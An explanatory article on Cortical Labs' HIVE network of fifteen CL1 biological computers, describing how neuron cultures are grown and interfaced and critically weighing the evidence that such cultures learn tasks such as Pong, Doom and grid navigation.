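# HIVE: Cortical Labs' network of fifteen biological computers

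## What is HIVE, and what is a CL1?

HIVE is a system of fifteen biological computers that work together on one task. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, Australia, built it from its own CL1 machines. A CL1 keeps human neurons (nerve cells) alive on a chip and lets software send signals to them and read their response. The company presented HIVE in Washington at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence (26 and 27 October 2026), a meeting on computing with lab-grown brain cells.

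Cortical Labs reported that linked CL1s were better than single ones at recognising symbols and steering a character through a grid. It also reported that the linked CL1s outscored a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a conventional program that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. The figures are preliminary and come from the company itself, according to WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), a Dutch news report from the second day of the conference.

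Cortical Labs links units because living cells are inconsistent. A culture, meaning one population of lab-grown neurons on one chip, may perform well today and worse tomorrow. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, argues that a useful system therefore cannot depend on one culture working perfectly every time. Johnson Zhou, a researcher there, adds that differences between cultures affect the final result less when several work together, so the system keeps the adaptability of living cells with less of their inconsistency. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) notes that the system could also keep running if one group of cells stopped responding. Both arguments are about reliability and would apply to any set of unreliable parts, living or not.

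### The company and the evidence

Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) dates the founding of Cortical Labs to 2019. Its founder and chief executive is Hon Weng Chong. The company became widely known in 2022, when it published an experiment in which neurons on an earlier chip, DishBrain, learned to play the video game Pong. It launched the CL1 in Barcelona on 2 March 2025, according to Refractor's *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*. Laboratories can buy a unit, which cost about US$35,000 at launch, or pay to use the company's own units over the internet.

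Since then Cortical Labs has begun to stack the machines like servers. In March 2026 Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) reported that the company had unveiled its first biological data centre, in Melbourne. According to Nexithon Technologies, that site ran 120 CL1s by October. A rack of twenty more went live in Singapore in August, in a joint project with the National University of Singapore and the data-centre developer DayOne (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*). HIVE is smaller than either installation, but unlike theirs, its units share a task.

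Andrés (2026), in *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena*, points out that each CL1 had worked alone until HIVE. The company had already run many units at once, though. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) tried the same settings on several CL1s in parallel and combined the scores, but only to judge the settings. Each culture steered its own character through its own game.

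That paper is also the fullest technical account of how the company prepares and uses its cultures. It is a company source: its lead author is Johnson Zhou, who speaks for HIVE, and its other authors work at Cortical Labs or the Honda Research Institute Europe. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) gives an outside view. Its authors are communications engineers at Dresden University of Technology who ran their experiments remotely on a CL1 in Melbourne.

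### From stem cell to culture

The neurons are grown from stem cells, not taken from a brain. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan describes the starting material as a small amount of blood or skin. Technicians isolate certain cells from it and turn them into stem cells, which can multiply indefinitely and develop into many types of cell. They then use these stem cells to produce as many neurons as they need.

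Laboratories can turn stem cells into neurons in two ways, and Kagan explained the trade-off between them to Refractor. The first is to switch on specific genes that neurons use. This is quick and produces a very pure population of cells, whereas a brain contains many types. The second is to expose the stem cells to small molecules that imitate the chemical signals in a developing foetal brain. This produces a more varied population, but the laboratory often does not know exactly which subtypes it has.

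Zhou and colleagues used chemical signals to turn stem cells into neurons. They made neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by blocking several of the signalling pathways that guide a stem cell's fate. They made neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, with a separate protocol. They froze the cortical cells on day 30 of development and the hippocampal cells on day 40, and stored both in liquid nitrogen. On the day of use, they thawed a vial and kept it only if more than 90 per cent of the cells were alive.

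The next step is plating, which puts the cells on a chip. The researchers first coated the chip with substances that neurons stick to. On some chips they then grew a layer of about 70,000 astrocytes, the brain's support cells. On others they placed a silicone ring around the electrodes to keep the neurons in place. They added the neurons in a five-microlitre drop. A week later they gave the culture a one-day dose of a drug that stops cells from dividing, so that leftover immature cells would not overgrow it.

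The culture then sits at 37°C in air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide, and someone replaces half of the nutrient solution three times a week. Over these weeks the neurons grow branches and connect with one another. The team let the cells mature for 60 days after plating before testing them, so the cortical neurons were about three months old when testing began.

A culture lives for up to six months, according to Cortical Labs' product page, *Introducing the CL1*. What it has learned is stored in its cells and their connections, so the learning is lost when the cells die, and the operator has to start again with a fresh chip.

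### How many neurons a unit holds

Published figures for the number of neurons in a CL1 range from 200,000 to 800,000. The lower figure matches the laboratory protocol of Zhou and colleagues, who plated 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons on each mixed chip. Their other cultures had only cortical neurons, which would mean 100,000 per chip if the protocol was otherwise the same. The company's demonstration with the shooting game *Doom* also used 200,000 neurons, according to Scientific American.

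The higher figure, 800,000, was the size of DishBrain, the 2022 system, which Refractor describes as a mixture of human and mouse neurons on a different type of chip. It also became the usual number for the CL1 once that machine was on sale. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives about 800,000 neurons per unit, and Schottlender and colleagues give the same figure for the machines they accessed over the internet. They did not plate those cells themselves, so the number probably came from the company. Scientific American reports that a unit "can house" about 800,000. That reads as a capacity, which would explain why the same article mentions 200,000 for an actual experiment.

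The Singapore rack shows how easily the two get mixed up. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million neurons for the rack, or 800,000 in each of its twenty units. Nexithon Technologies reports roughly 200,000 per unit, or four million in all.

For the mixed cultures in the company's published grid experiments, 200,000 is the better figure because the people who plated the cells counted them. That was the starting count, and some cells die afterwards. If HIVE's fifteen cultures followed the same recipe, the system began with about three million neurons in total. The higher figure of 800,000 per culture would give twelve million.

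### Flat cultures and organoids

A CL1 culture is not an organoid, although the Washington conference is named after organoids. An organoid is a three-dimensional clump of cells that grows from stem cells and organises itself into something like a piece of an organ. Brain organoids reproduce some of the cell types in a developing brain and some of their spatial arrangement. In the flat cultures that Zhou and colleagues describe, the neurons spread over the surface of the chip, in some cases on top of a layer of astrocytes. Headlines that use the term "mini-brains", such as the one on Andrés's article, blur this difference.

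Other groups do compute with organoids. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to them, much as Cortical Labs does with CL1s, and connects each organoid to eight electrodes, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*. The term "organoid intelligence" is now used loosely for the whole field, including work with flat cultures.

The flat form is practical because the cells lie directly on the electrodes, and researchers can watch them under a microscope because the CL1's array is mostly glass. But a sheet of neurons has none of the layers and regions of a brain. Whether that matters for computing is an open question, including within Cortical Labs. Kagan told Refractor about the search for a "Minimal Viable Brain", the smallest set of cell types and connections that can process information flexibly, and said his team does not yet know what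 belongs in it.

### The chip and its life support

The electrode array sits under the culture and is a grid of metal contacts that both stimulate the neurons and record from them. Schottlender and colleagues describe a flat array of 8 square millimetres with 64 electrodes, of which users can address 60. Zhou and colleagues give the number as 60, and Refractor gives it as 59. The extra electrode is probably a reference contact against which the device measures the others.

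The chip has sixty electrodes for 200,000 neurons, or more than 3,000 neurons per electrode, and each electrode picks up mainly the cells close to it. The software therefore receives only a coarse sample of the network's activity, and it can stimulate the network only through those same electrodes.

DishBrain had used a much denser chip. Kagan told Refractor that Cortical Labs abandoned it because it was opaque, which hid the cells, and because it could not fully remove the electric charge left by stimulation. Over long periods that charge built up and harmed the neurons. On the simpler array, an electrode that puts in two microamps of current can also take two microamps out. Zhou and colleagues balanced their pulses in this way, with a negative phase and then a matching positive one.

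The rest of the CL1's housing keeps the cells alive by filtering out waste products, holding the temperature steady, mixing gases and pumping nutrient solution past the cells. Cortical Labs advertises the unit as self-contained, with recordings, applications and life support all on the device. In their 2026 study, however, Zhou and colleagues used the built-in pump for only one of four groups of cultures. For the other three, they used the CL1 as a small incubator and changed the nutrient solution by hand every day.

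Remote users deal with none of this. They connect to a CL1 through the company's online service, Cortical Cloud, using either a graphical interface or a programming interface that lets a program address the device in real time. The user sets the strength, frequency and duration of the pulses and chooses which electrodes deliver them. The device returns a stream of spikes. A spike is the brief electrical pulse of a firing neuron, as an electrode detects it. The electrodes pick up a continuous, noisy voltage, and a detection program on the device reduces it to a list of events, each with an electrode number and a time.

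### From stimulation to action and back

Pulses and spikes have no built-in meaning, so to give a culture a task, researchers have to decide how to turn the task into stimulation and how to turn spikes into an answer. Zhou and colleagues divide this process into encoding, the culture's response, decoding and feedback. Their grid game is a simple example. A character stands in a small walled grid with food somewhere in it that gives off a smell. At each step the character can move forward, turn left or turn right.

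Encoding turns information about the task into electrical stimulation. The game supplies a single number: −1 if the smell is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind. The software translates this number, *s*, into a pulse frequency. With a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 60 pulses per second, two of the values that worked well in the study, the rule is

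frequency = 4 + 56 × (*s* + 1) / 2

so that "left" becomes 4 pulses per second, "ahead" 32 and "right or behind" 60. All electrodes in one region of the chip deliver the same pulses at the same time.

If the food lies straight ahead, the culture receives 32 pulses per second, and activity spreads from the stimulated region through the network. Decoding turns the resulting spikes into an action. The researchers assigned three other regions of the chip to the three possible actions. The software counts the spikes in each and picks the region whose count most exceeds its usual background activity. If that is the "forward" region, the character moves forward.

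After the action, the culture receives feedback, which is stimulation whose pattern depends on how well the action served the task. The step forward has brought the character closer to the food, so the culture receives five short, regular bursts of pulses. If the character had walked into a wall, the culture would have received irregular pulses on randomly chosen electrodes. This feedback is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's idea that networks of neurons change in ways that make their input more predictable, so regular stimulation can serve as a reward and irregular stimulation as a penalty.

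The character now stands on a new square, the game computes a new value for the smell, and the cycle starts again. This is a closed loop because the culture's output changes the task, and the changed task feeds back to the culture. The loop is slow, taking six to twelve seconds per move at the best settings in the study, where the encoding phase lasted two or four seconds and the feedback twice as long.

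Zhou and colleagues write the path from the game's information *x* to the action *y* as *y* = *d*(*b*(*e*(*x*))), where *e* is the encoding, *b* the biological network and *d* the decoding. In their experiment, *e*, *d* and the rule for feedback stayed fixed throughout a trial. So if the character found the food more often as the trial went on, and the improvement was more than luck, then *b* had changed.

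Other experiments on the CL1 divide the work between software and neurons differently. Schottlender and colleagues tested whether a CL1 culture could tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones. They began with an open loop, in which they stimulated the culture with patterns representing the images and gave no feedback. They used the recorded responses to train a conventional classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. They then closed the loop, using the trained classifier as the decoder and giving feedback after every answer. The classifier no longer changed at that stage, so further improvement could still come from the culture. But because the classifier had already learned which responses went with which digit, a high score reflects both the program and the neurons.

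## Can neurons in a dish learn a task?

A culture has learned a task if experience has changed how it responds in a way that makes it better at the task. A rising score alone does not show this, because the score can also rise when software in the loop learns, when the cells become more active, or by luck.

Over the past three decades, laboratories have connected cultures of neurons to simulated or robotic bodies. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review of the field, describes early systems in which a culture steered a simulated animal and, later, kept a simulated aircraft level. Not all such systems involved learning. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* notes that some simulated animals avoided obstacles or followed objects through fixed responses alone.

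### The Pong experiment

In the DishBrain experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures to a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle moves up and down to intercept a ball. Both lead authors held shares in Cortical Labs. Some cultures began with about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others with about a million cells derived from human stem cells. The chip had about 26,000 electrodes. The software recorded from 1,024 of them and stimulated the cells through eight.

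Those eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Which electrode fired depended on how high or low the ball was relative to the paddle. The pulse frequency rose linearly as the ball approached, from 4 pulses per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.

The software moved the paddle by counting spikes in two sets of "motor" regions every 10 milliseconds. More activity in one set moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Most cultures are more active in some places than others, so the software scaled the activity of each set towards a common target. It had no other adjustable weights and no trained decoder. In pilot tests, the team found that the chip sometimes registered its own stimulation as neural activity, so in the main experiment the software ignored the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

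After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at twice the voltage, delivered to random electrodes at random times. It then received no stimulation for four seconds before the ball set off again in a random direction.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining fifteen. They used three control groups: chips that held nutrient solution but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a program that moved the paddle with random noise.

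| Group | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 min | Hits per rally, last 15 min | Rallies without a hit, first 5 min | Rallies without a hit, last 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cultures | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Mouse cultures | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Chips without cells | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Unstimulated cultures | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 58.5% | 57.0% |
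| Random noise | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 53.5% | 55.6% |

Only the stimulated cultures improved significantly. Hits per rally rose by about two thirds in human cultures and by just under a third in mouse cultures. But the human cultures started worse than a chip with no cells on it, and about half their gain only brought them up to that level. In the last fifteen minutes, the human cultures were 29 per cent better than the empty chips and still missed the first ball in almost half of all rallies.

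The statistical tests also treat the 138 sessions with human cells as separate observations, although they came from only 11 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. The experimenters also knew which condition they were testing, although software ran the games.

Other controls rule out some simple explanations. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not improve on the same chip. More paddle movement does not explain the result either, because the random-noise program moved the paddle more than any other group and the extra movement did not improve its play.

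In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback across 486 sessions. One group of cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. For a second group, a miss led to silence and a restart. For a third, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. All three groups received the ball's position, but only the first improved significantly within a session. The group with silent feedback still ended up ahead of the group with none. The ball's position alone was therefore not enough for the cultures to improve significantly, and what happened after a miss affected their performance.

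### Why might random pulses work as a penalty?

The design comes from Friston's free energy principle. According to this theory, a system such as a brain carries an implicit model of its surroundings and acts to keep its input unsurprising. The surprise of an observation *o* is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is its probability under the model, so less likely observations are more surprising. A system usually cannot calculate its surprise directly, but it can reduce variational free energy, which is an upper bound on the surprise.

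The system can do this by revising its model to fit the input or by acting so that the input fits the model. Friston calls the whole process active inference. In Pong, revising the model does not help with the pulses after a miss, because they are unpredictable, so the system can avoid them only by hitting the ball.

Kagan and colleagues tested the theory by measuring the entropy of the culture's own activity as a stand-in for its average surprise. For a spike that occurs in a given time window with probability *p*, the entropy is

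H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A spike with a 50% chance of occurring has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. One with a 10% chance has 0.47 bits. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. However, when the team adjusted entropy for the number of spikes, it was even higher after silent feedback, which contained no random pulses. The researchers point out that the ball's restart was itself unpredictable in that condition, and they call the evidence for the theory supportive but not conclusive.

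Ordinary neural plasticity might explain the results just as well. Hebbian plasticity strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and homeostatic plasticity keeps neurons' overall activity within a normal range. The rapid burst after a hit could then stabilise the connections that had just produced the hit, while the pulses after a miss could disrupt the connections behind the miss. Kagan and colleagues raise this possibility and regard it as one way the free energy principle might operate.

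A simpler alternative explanation is stimulation avoidance. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* describes earlier experiments in which researchers stimulated a culture and stopped once it responded as they wanted. A culture could learn this way without predicting anything. The Pong experiment cannot fully rule this out, because the pulses after a miss were stronger as well as less predictable than those after a hit, and they lasted forty times as long. The silent condition is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because stimulation stopped after a miss and the cultures still played better than those given no feedback. A cleaner test would use pulses of equal number and strength after hits and misses and vary only their regularity.

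Robbins and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-rich material without cells, improved at Pong. The cell-free chips in the DishBrain study did not improve, so this effect does not explain that study's results. But since a hydrogel can improve at Pong, a better score is weak evidence of anything specific to neurons.

### Did the cultures learn faster than software?

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compares DishBrain cultures with three deep reinforcement-learning programs, DQN, A2C and PPO, which learn by trial and error using artificial neural networks. A2C and PPO directly adjust how they choose actions. Kagan is one of the paper's authors.

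The study examined sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers stopped each program after 70. They trained 150 copies of each program from different random starting points and tried three types of input: a 40-by-40-pixel image, four coordinates for the ball and paddle, and two numbers for the ball that imitated the stimulation a culture received.

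Whether the programs received the image or the four coordinates, human and mouse cultures made more hits per rally than all three programs over the last fifteen minutes, and only the cultures improved significantly on that measure. The differences were less clear on other measures. For instance, when the programs received the image, human cultures had significantly fewer rallies without a hit than PPO, but not than DQN or A2C.

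Seventy rallies is very little training for such programs, so the result concerns early learning rather than the level each learner finally reaches. The choice of inputs may also have held the programs back. According to the paper, programs in the four-coordinate version received only the change in each coordinate between two frames. This shows the ball's direction but not whether it is above or below the paddle. The two-number version left out the paddle, whereas a culture's stimulation depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle. The study would be more convincing if at least one program had received that relative position.

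### Who learned to play Doom?

*Doom* is a much harder game, with corridors, enemies and three-dimensional movement. Sean Cole, an independent programmer, connected it to a CL1 in about a week, according to HotHardware's *A Petri Dish Of Human Brain Neurons Just Learned How To Play*. Cortical Labs released a video of the result in February 2026, in which the company's Alon Loeffler says the neurons play like a beginner and often die in the game.

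In this set-up, unlike in Pong, the software around the neurons also learns. In Cole's published code, *doom-neuron*, the encoder is an artificial neural network. It takes in the screen and the distances to nearby walls, then chooses which electrodes deliver pulses, how often and how strongly. A decoder converts the culture's spike counts into movements and shots. PPO trains the encoder and, by default, the decoder. A comment in the code, reproduced on the documentation site Mintlify, suggests that training would not work reasonably well without a trainable encoder.

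This means the software may have learned the game, with the cells only relaying signals. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, argues this and quotes Cole's remark that the decoder tends to become a "policy head", meaning it starts to choose the actions itself. In the version of Cole's notes now online, that remark applies to an optional, more complex decoder, and Cole adds that random spikes from the simulator he tested it with may have caused the problem. Buntz also quotes a line in the code stating that the CL1 "performs NO computation", but that line describes a program that passes pulses and spike counts back and forth, so it doesn't show what the neurons do.

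Cole offers three replies. For the video he used a simple linear decoder, which can only add up weighted spike counts. When he replaced the real spikes with zeros or random numbers, the system learned nothing. And when he froze the encoder during testing, the reward still improved.

The test in the second reply shows only that information about the game reached the decoder through the neurons. Without spikes, a linear decoder of this kind has nothing to add up and gives every action the same score, and random spikes give it no information about the game. The test does not show that the neurons changed, because cells that always responded to each pulse in the same way could also carry that information, and PPO could then learn to use it. The same doubt applies to a finding, reported by Scientific American, that neurons and algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. If "alone" meant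 with the spikes removed, the algorithm had no information about the game.

The test with the frozen encoder is better evidence, because any improvement after the encoder was frozen must come from the culture, the decoder or chance. Cole's notes do not mention freezing the decoder in the same test, and they give no figures. A much stronger test would freeze both and compare the culture with a simulated network that responds but cannot change. For now, the *Doom* demonstration shows that a CL1 can take part in a complex game at a usable speed, but it is weak evidence that the neurons learned to play.

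### Handwritten digits

Classification experiments raise the same problem in a simpler form. In *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025), researchers stimulated a culture with a different pattern for each digit from 0 to 9 and trained a linear program to recognise the responses. In this approach, called reservoir computing, the culture only has to respond differently to different inputs, and the program does the learning. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* states explicitly that its experiment tests encoding and decoding, not whether organoids learn.

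The Dresden experiment on zeros and ones added feedback after the decoder had stopped changing. In the best case, accuracy rose from 91.9 per cent without feedback to 95.6 per cent with it, so the culture may have contributed 3.7 percentage points.

Even that small gain is uncertain. Schottlender and colleagues used a single culture and report the best session for each method. The winning method, which translated brightness into the spacing of short bursts, had 55 sessions with varying settings, while the others had one to seven, so it had more chances to score well by luck. With all the other methods, accuracy fell once feedback began, in one case from 85.9 to 62.1 per cent. A fixed decoder becomes less accurate if the culture's responses shift, so these falls suggest that the cells did change, though not in a useful direction. The researchers did not test feedback unrelated to the answers,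 so it is unclear whether the correct feedback caused the gain.

With four digits to choose from, the culture and decoder together were 50.6 per cent accurate, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They were much less reliable than with two digits.

### Organoids that balance a pole

The best evidence from outside Cortical Labs comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. None of the researchers there works for the company, but two of them wrote a 2025 paper with Kagan on setting up a laboratory for this kind of research (cited by Zhou and colleagues). Robbins and colleagues trained brain organoids from mouse stem cells on the cart-pole problem, a standard test in control engineering in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole standing on it. An attempt ends when the pole tilts more than 16 degrees.

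The team first stimulated individual neurons to find out which ones activated which others. Then, before training, they chose two neurons to receive the pole's angle as a pulse frequency, two whose spikes would push the cart, and five to twelve others for feedback.

Feedback came only after the pole had fallen, and only if the average of the last five attempts was worse than the average of the last twenty. The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the organoid received no feedback. In the second, software stimulated five of the feedback neurons at random. In the third, a reinforcement-learning program tracked which pairs of neurons had led to better balancing when stimulated, and favoured those pairs.

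The team set the threshold for success by simulating controllers that pushed at random and taking the top 1 per cent of the best one's performance, which came to 20.5 seconds. A 15-minute training cycle counted as successful if the organoid's better attempts lasted longer than that. The coached organoids succeeded in 22.8 per cent of cycles, compared with 4.4 per cent with random feedback and 2.3 per cent with none. In longer experiments that used only the coach, the success rate was 45.4 per cent.

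The published version appeared in *Cell Reports* in 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the main success rates as 46 per cent with the coach and 4.5 per cent with random feedback. These figures closely match those for the preprint's coach-only experiments and its random cycles, which came from different types of experiment. Comparing 22.8 with 4.4 per cent is fairer because the conditions alternated, and the difference is still fivefold. However, random feedback stimulated five neurons at a time and the coach only two, so the conditions differed in more than the choice of neurons. The researchers also chose new input and output neurons if an organoid never balanced the pole for 10 seconds in its first cycle, so the success rates do not represent arbitrary organoids with arbitrary connections.

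This system also had a learning program, but the program could not balance the pole itself. It acted only after an attempt ended, by sending brief pulses to neurons that neither received the pole's angle nor moved the cart. The next attempt could go better only if the tissue responded differently. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part, told UC Santa Cruz that the result shows that cortical tissue itself is capable of adaptive computation, even without dopamine, a body or sensory experience.

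### Does this count as learning?

A sceptic can still object that the changes do not last. Kagan and colleagues trained cultures over several days and found no robust improvement from one day to the next, as the cultures seemed to start afresh in every session. According to UC Santa Cruz, organoids trained for 15 minutes were back at their starting performance after 45 minutes of rest. Such a brief effect could come from a temporary change in how easily the neurons fire rather than from new or stronger connections.

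Kagan and colleagues reply that they used cortical cells, which do not specialise in long-term memory. David Haussler, one of the Santa Cruz researchers, suspects that lasting improvement will require organoids with several brain regions. Neither group has shown this yet. Some evidence suggests that the necessary biology exists. *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (2025) reports short- and long-term changes in the strength of connections in human organoids. The layout of a culture may also matter. In *Application of Hierarchical Dissociated Neural Network in Closed-Loop Hybrid System*, cultures steered a robot towards objects, and only those with a structured layout, not those grown at random, became faster. In one example the search time fell from 360 to 279 seconds.

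Cultures that forget within an hour may still have learned something, but the forgetting limits how useful that learning is. If the cultures in HIVE forget as quickly, each unit has to relearn its task at every session.

Another objection is that any stimulation might improve a culture's performance, even if it is unrelated to the culture's actions. A control would give one culture the feedback that another earned, so that it received the same pulses but they had no connection with its own play. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game among the experiments still to do. The random feedback at Santa Cruz comes close to such a control, because the organoids received pulses after poor performance but no coach selected which neurons to stimulate. It raised the success rate only from 2.3 to 4.4 per cent, so most of the improvement there depended on the coach's choice of neurons.

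## How well does a single CL1 navigate a simple grid?

In their grid study, Zhou and colleagues had 26 cultures steer a character towards food in a small simulated world, for more than 4,000 hours in total. In the best runs, the share of correct moves rose from 39 per cent in the first of five episodes to 53 per cent in the last. Random moves would be correct 33 per cent of the time. The researchers take the rise as evidence of learning, but they selected those runs by their scores, which alone could have produced at least part of the rise.

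The study first appeared in May 2026 and was revised on 2 October. The revision has a NeurIPS 2026 footer, which normally means that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has accepted the paper. The conference's main meeting in Sydney is scheduled for 6 to 12 December (NeurIPS, 2026), so Nield (2026) cannot be right to say, in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, that the researchers had already presented the work there by the end of October.

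### The task

The character follows the smell of food, which fades exponentially with distance, through a 6-by-6 grid surrounded by barriers. The food appears on a random square and moves elsewhere once the character reaches it. The character earns 2 points for reaching the food and loses 0.2 for hitting a barrier. Any other move earns a small amount if the smell gets stronger and loses a small amount if it gets weaker.

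The odour sensor has only three values, and +1 means that the food is either to the right or behind. Turning right works in both cases, because if the food was behind the character, it is now on the right, and a second right turn makes the character face it. Three rules are therefore enough to play well: turn left at −1, go forward at 0 and turn right at +1. Zhou and colleagues count a move as correct if it follows these rules. They kept the task simple so that they could study the stimulation itself rather than the problem of translating a complicated world into pulses.

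The task is difficult for the culture because it receives the direction of the food as a pulse frequency but must respond with activity at a particular place on the chip. All the stimulating electrodes fire together, so no electrode stands for "left". In the first half of the study, the stimulated region was on the opposite side of the chip from the response regions. The researchers found this layout limiting because the neurons did not cover the chip evenly. In the second half, they put the stimulated region in the centre and the three response regions around it at equal distances, so that no action had the advantage of being closer.

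### One move in detail

If the software uses a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 40 pulses per second, it converts the sensor value of −1 for food on the left to 4 pulses per second. Food straight ahead would give 22, and food to the right or behind would give 40. Over a two-second encoding phase, the culture would receive 8, 44 or 80 pulses, respectively.

The software then compares the spike count in each response region with that region's spontaneous activity just before the episode. In an invented example, the "left" region produces 30 spikes where 20 are usual, the "forward" region 55 where 50 are usual, and the "right" region 36 where 40 are usual. The "forward" region has the most spikes, but the "left" region has the largest increase relative to its usual level, so the character turns left, which is correct.

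Although this turn is correct, the study's description implies that the culture receives four seconds of random pulses, just as it would for a wrong turn or a collision. Regular bursts follow only when the reward is above zero. Turning on the spot leaves the character at the same distance from the food, so the smell does not change and the reward is zero. Each electrode in the stimulated and response regions has a one-in-three chance of being used in the random feedback.

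The culture receives the regular bursts only after a step towards the food or onto it. If the theory behind the feedback is right, this can teach the culture when to go forward, but it does not directly indicate which way to turn.

### The search for good settings

The researchers did not know which pulses would work, so they varied six parameters and called each combination of values a setting. A tick is the unit of time in which the software delivers pulses. Ticks per second and ticks per move together determine how long each encoding phase lasts.

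| Parameter | First stage | Second stage | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency (pulses per second) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum frequency (pulses per second) | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80 |
| Current (microamps) | 1, 2, 2.5 | 2, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pulse width (microseconds) | 40, 80, 160 | 40, 80 | 40, 80 |
| Ticks per second | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ticks per move | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4 | 4 |
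| Number of settings | 1,296 | 64 | 12 |

In the first stage, sixteen cultures of mixed cortical and hippocampal neurons played games of 30 moves. Seven grew inside a silicone ring and nine on a layer of astrocytes. The researchers then trained a conventional machine-learning model to predict whether a setting of the six parameters would score in the top 1 per cent. The maximum frequency mattered most, and 40 to 60 pulses per second worked best. Stronger current, shorter pulses and quicker moves also helped.

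The threshold for a top score in this stage was the 99th percentile of scores from simulated random spikes. Random spikes would pass this threshold in 1% of trials, or about thirteen of 1,296, so some of the good settings may have scored well by chance.

In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues tested the 64 most promising settings on ten other cultures, which contained only cortical neurons. Five of these cultures played single games of 150 moves. The other five played five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes' rest between them. The researchers tried each setting four times. They then named twelve settings that consistently improved on the baselines.

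Those twelve settings are all the combinations of three maximum frequencies, two pulse widths and two tick rates, with the other parameters fixed. If twelve of the 64 settings had done well by chance, they would rarely form a complete set like this. Either similar settings produce similar results, which would support the study, or the researchers chose the best values for each parameter and counted the combinations, in which case some of the twelve may not have done well individually.

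### What the cultures scored

The study reports a normalised score, the reward earned as a share of the maximum possible. With the best settings, cultures scored 3.6 times the "culture baseline" in the 150-move game and 5.6 times in the five-episode game. They scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as much, respectively, as a DQN given the same number of moves.

For the culture baseline, the researchers replayed recordings of spontaneous neural activity through the decoder, so the character moved according to real spikes that had no connection with where the food was. Beating this baseline shows that the stimulation influenced the character's moves in a useful way, but not that anything changed during the game. A culture that happened to respond to 22 pulses per second in the "forward" region from the start would also beat the baseline.

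The better measure of learning is whether the share of correct moves rises from one episode to the next. Zhou and colleagues calculated it for the five-episode game:

| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 | Trend per episode (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 39.3% | 32.7% | 36.5% | 39.0% | 52.8% | +3.3 |
| Top 5% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 36.6% | 39.8% | 43.7% | +1.8 |
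| Top 10% | 35.5% | 35.3% | 35.7% | 38.2% | 42.0% | +1.6 |
| Bottom 1% | 21.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 18.0% | 15.9% | −1.2 |
| Chips without cells | 6.6% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% | +0.5 |

The rise in the top 1 per cent comes almost entirely from the last episode. Over the first four episodes the trend is only 0.3 percentage points per episode, and the cultures did no better in the fourth than in the first. The broader groups improved more steadily but by less. Zhou and colleagues describe a progression that starts in the third episode and suggest that the delay might reflect slower, longer-term adaptation. Five episodes are too few to show whether the jump at the end was the start of a lasting improvement or a single good episode.

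They also found a change in the cells' activity. In an example from the first episode, the stimulation mainly excited neurons near the stimulating electrodes. By the fifth episode, activity had spread into the response regions and the character's path had become more direct. Learning should produce changes like these, but this example was chosen for its good result, so it cannot show how common the change was.

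### What do the controls rule out?

The chips without cells held only nutrient solution and ran with settings matched to those of the cultures. They were right less than 10 per cent of the time and improved very little, so the electronics alone do not guide the character to the food. This matters because earlier work had found stimulation leaking into the recordings.

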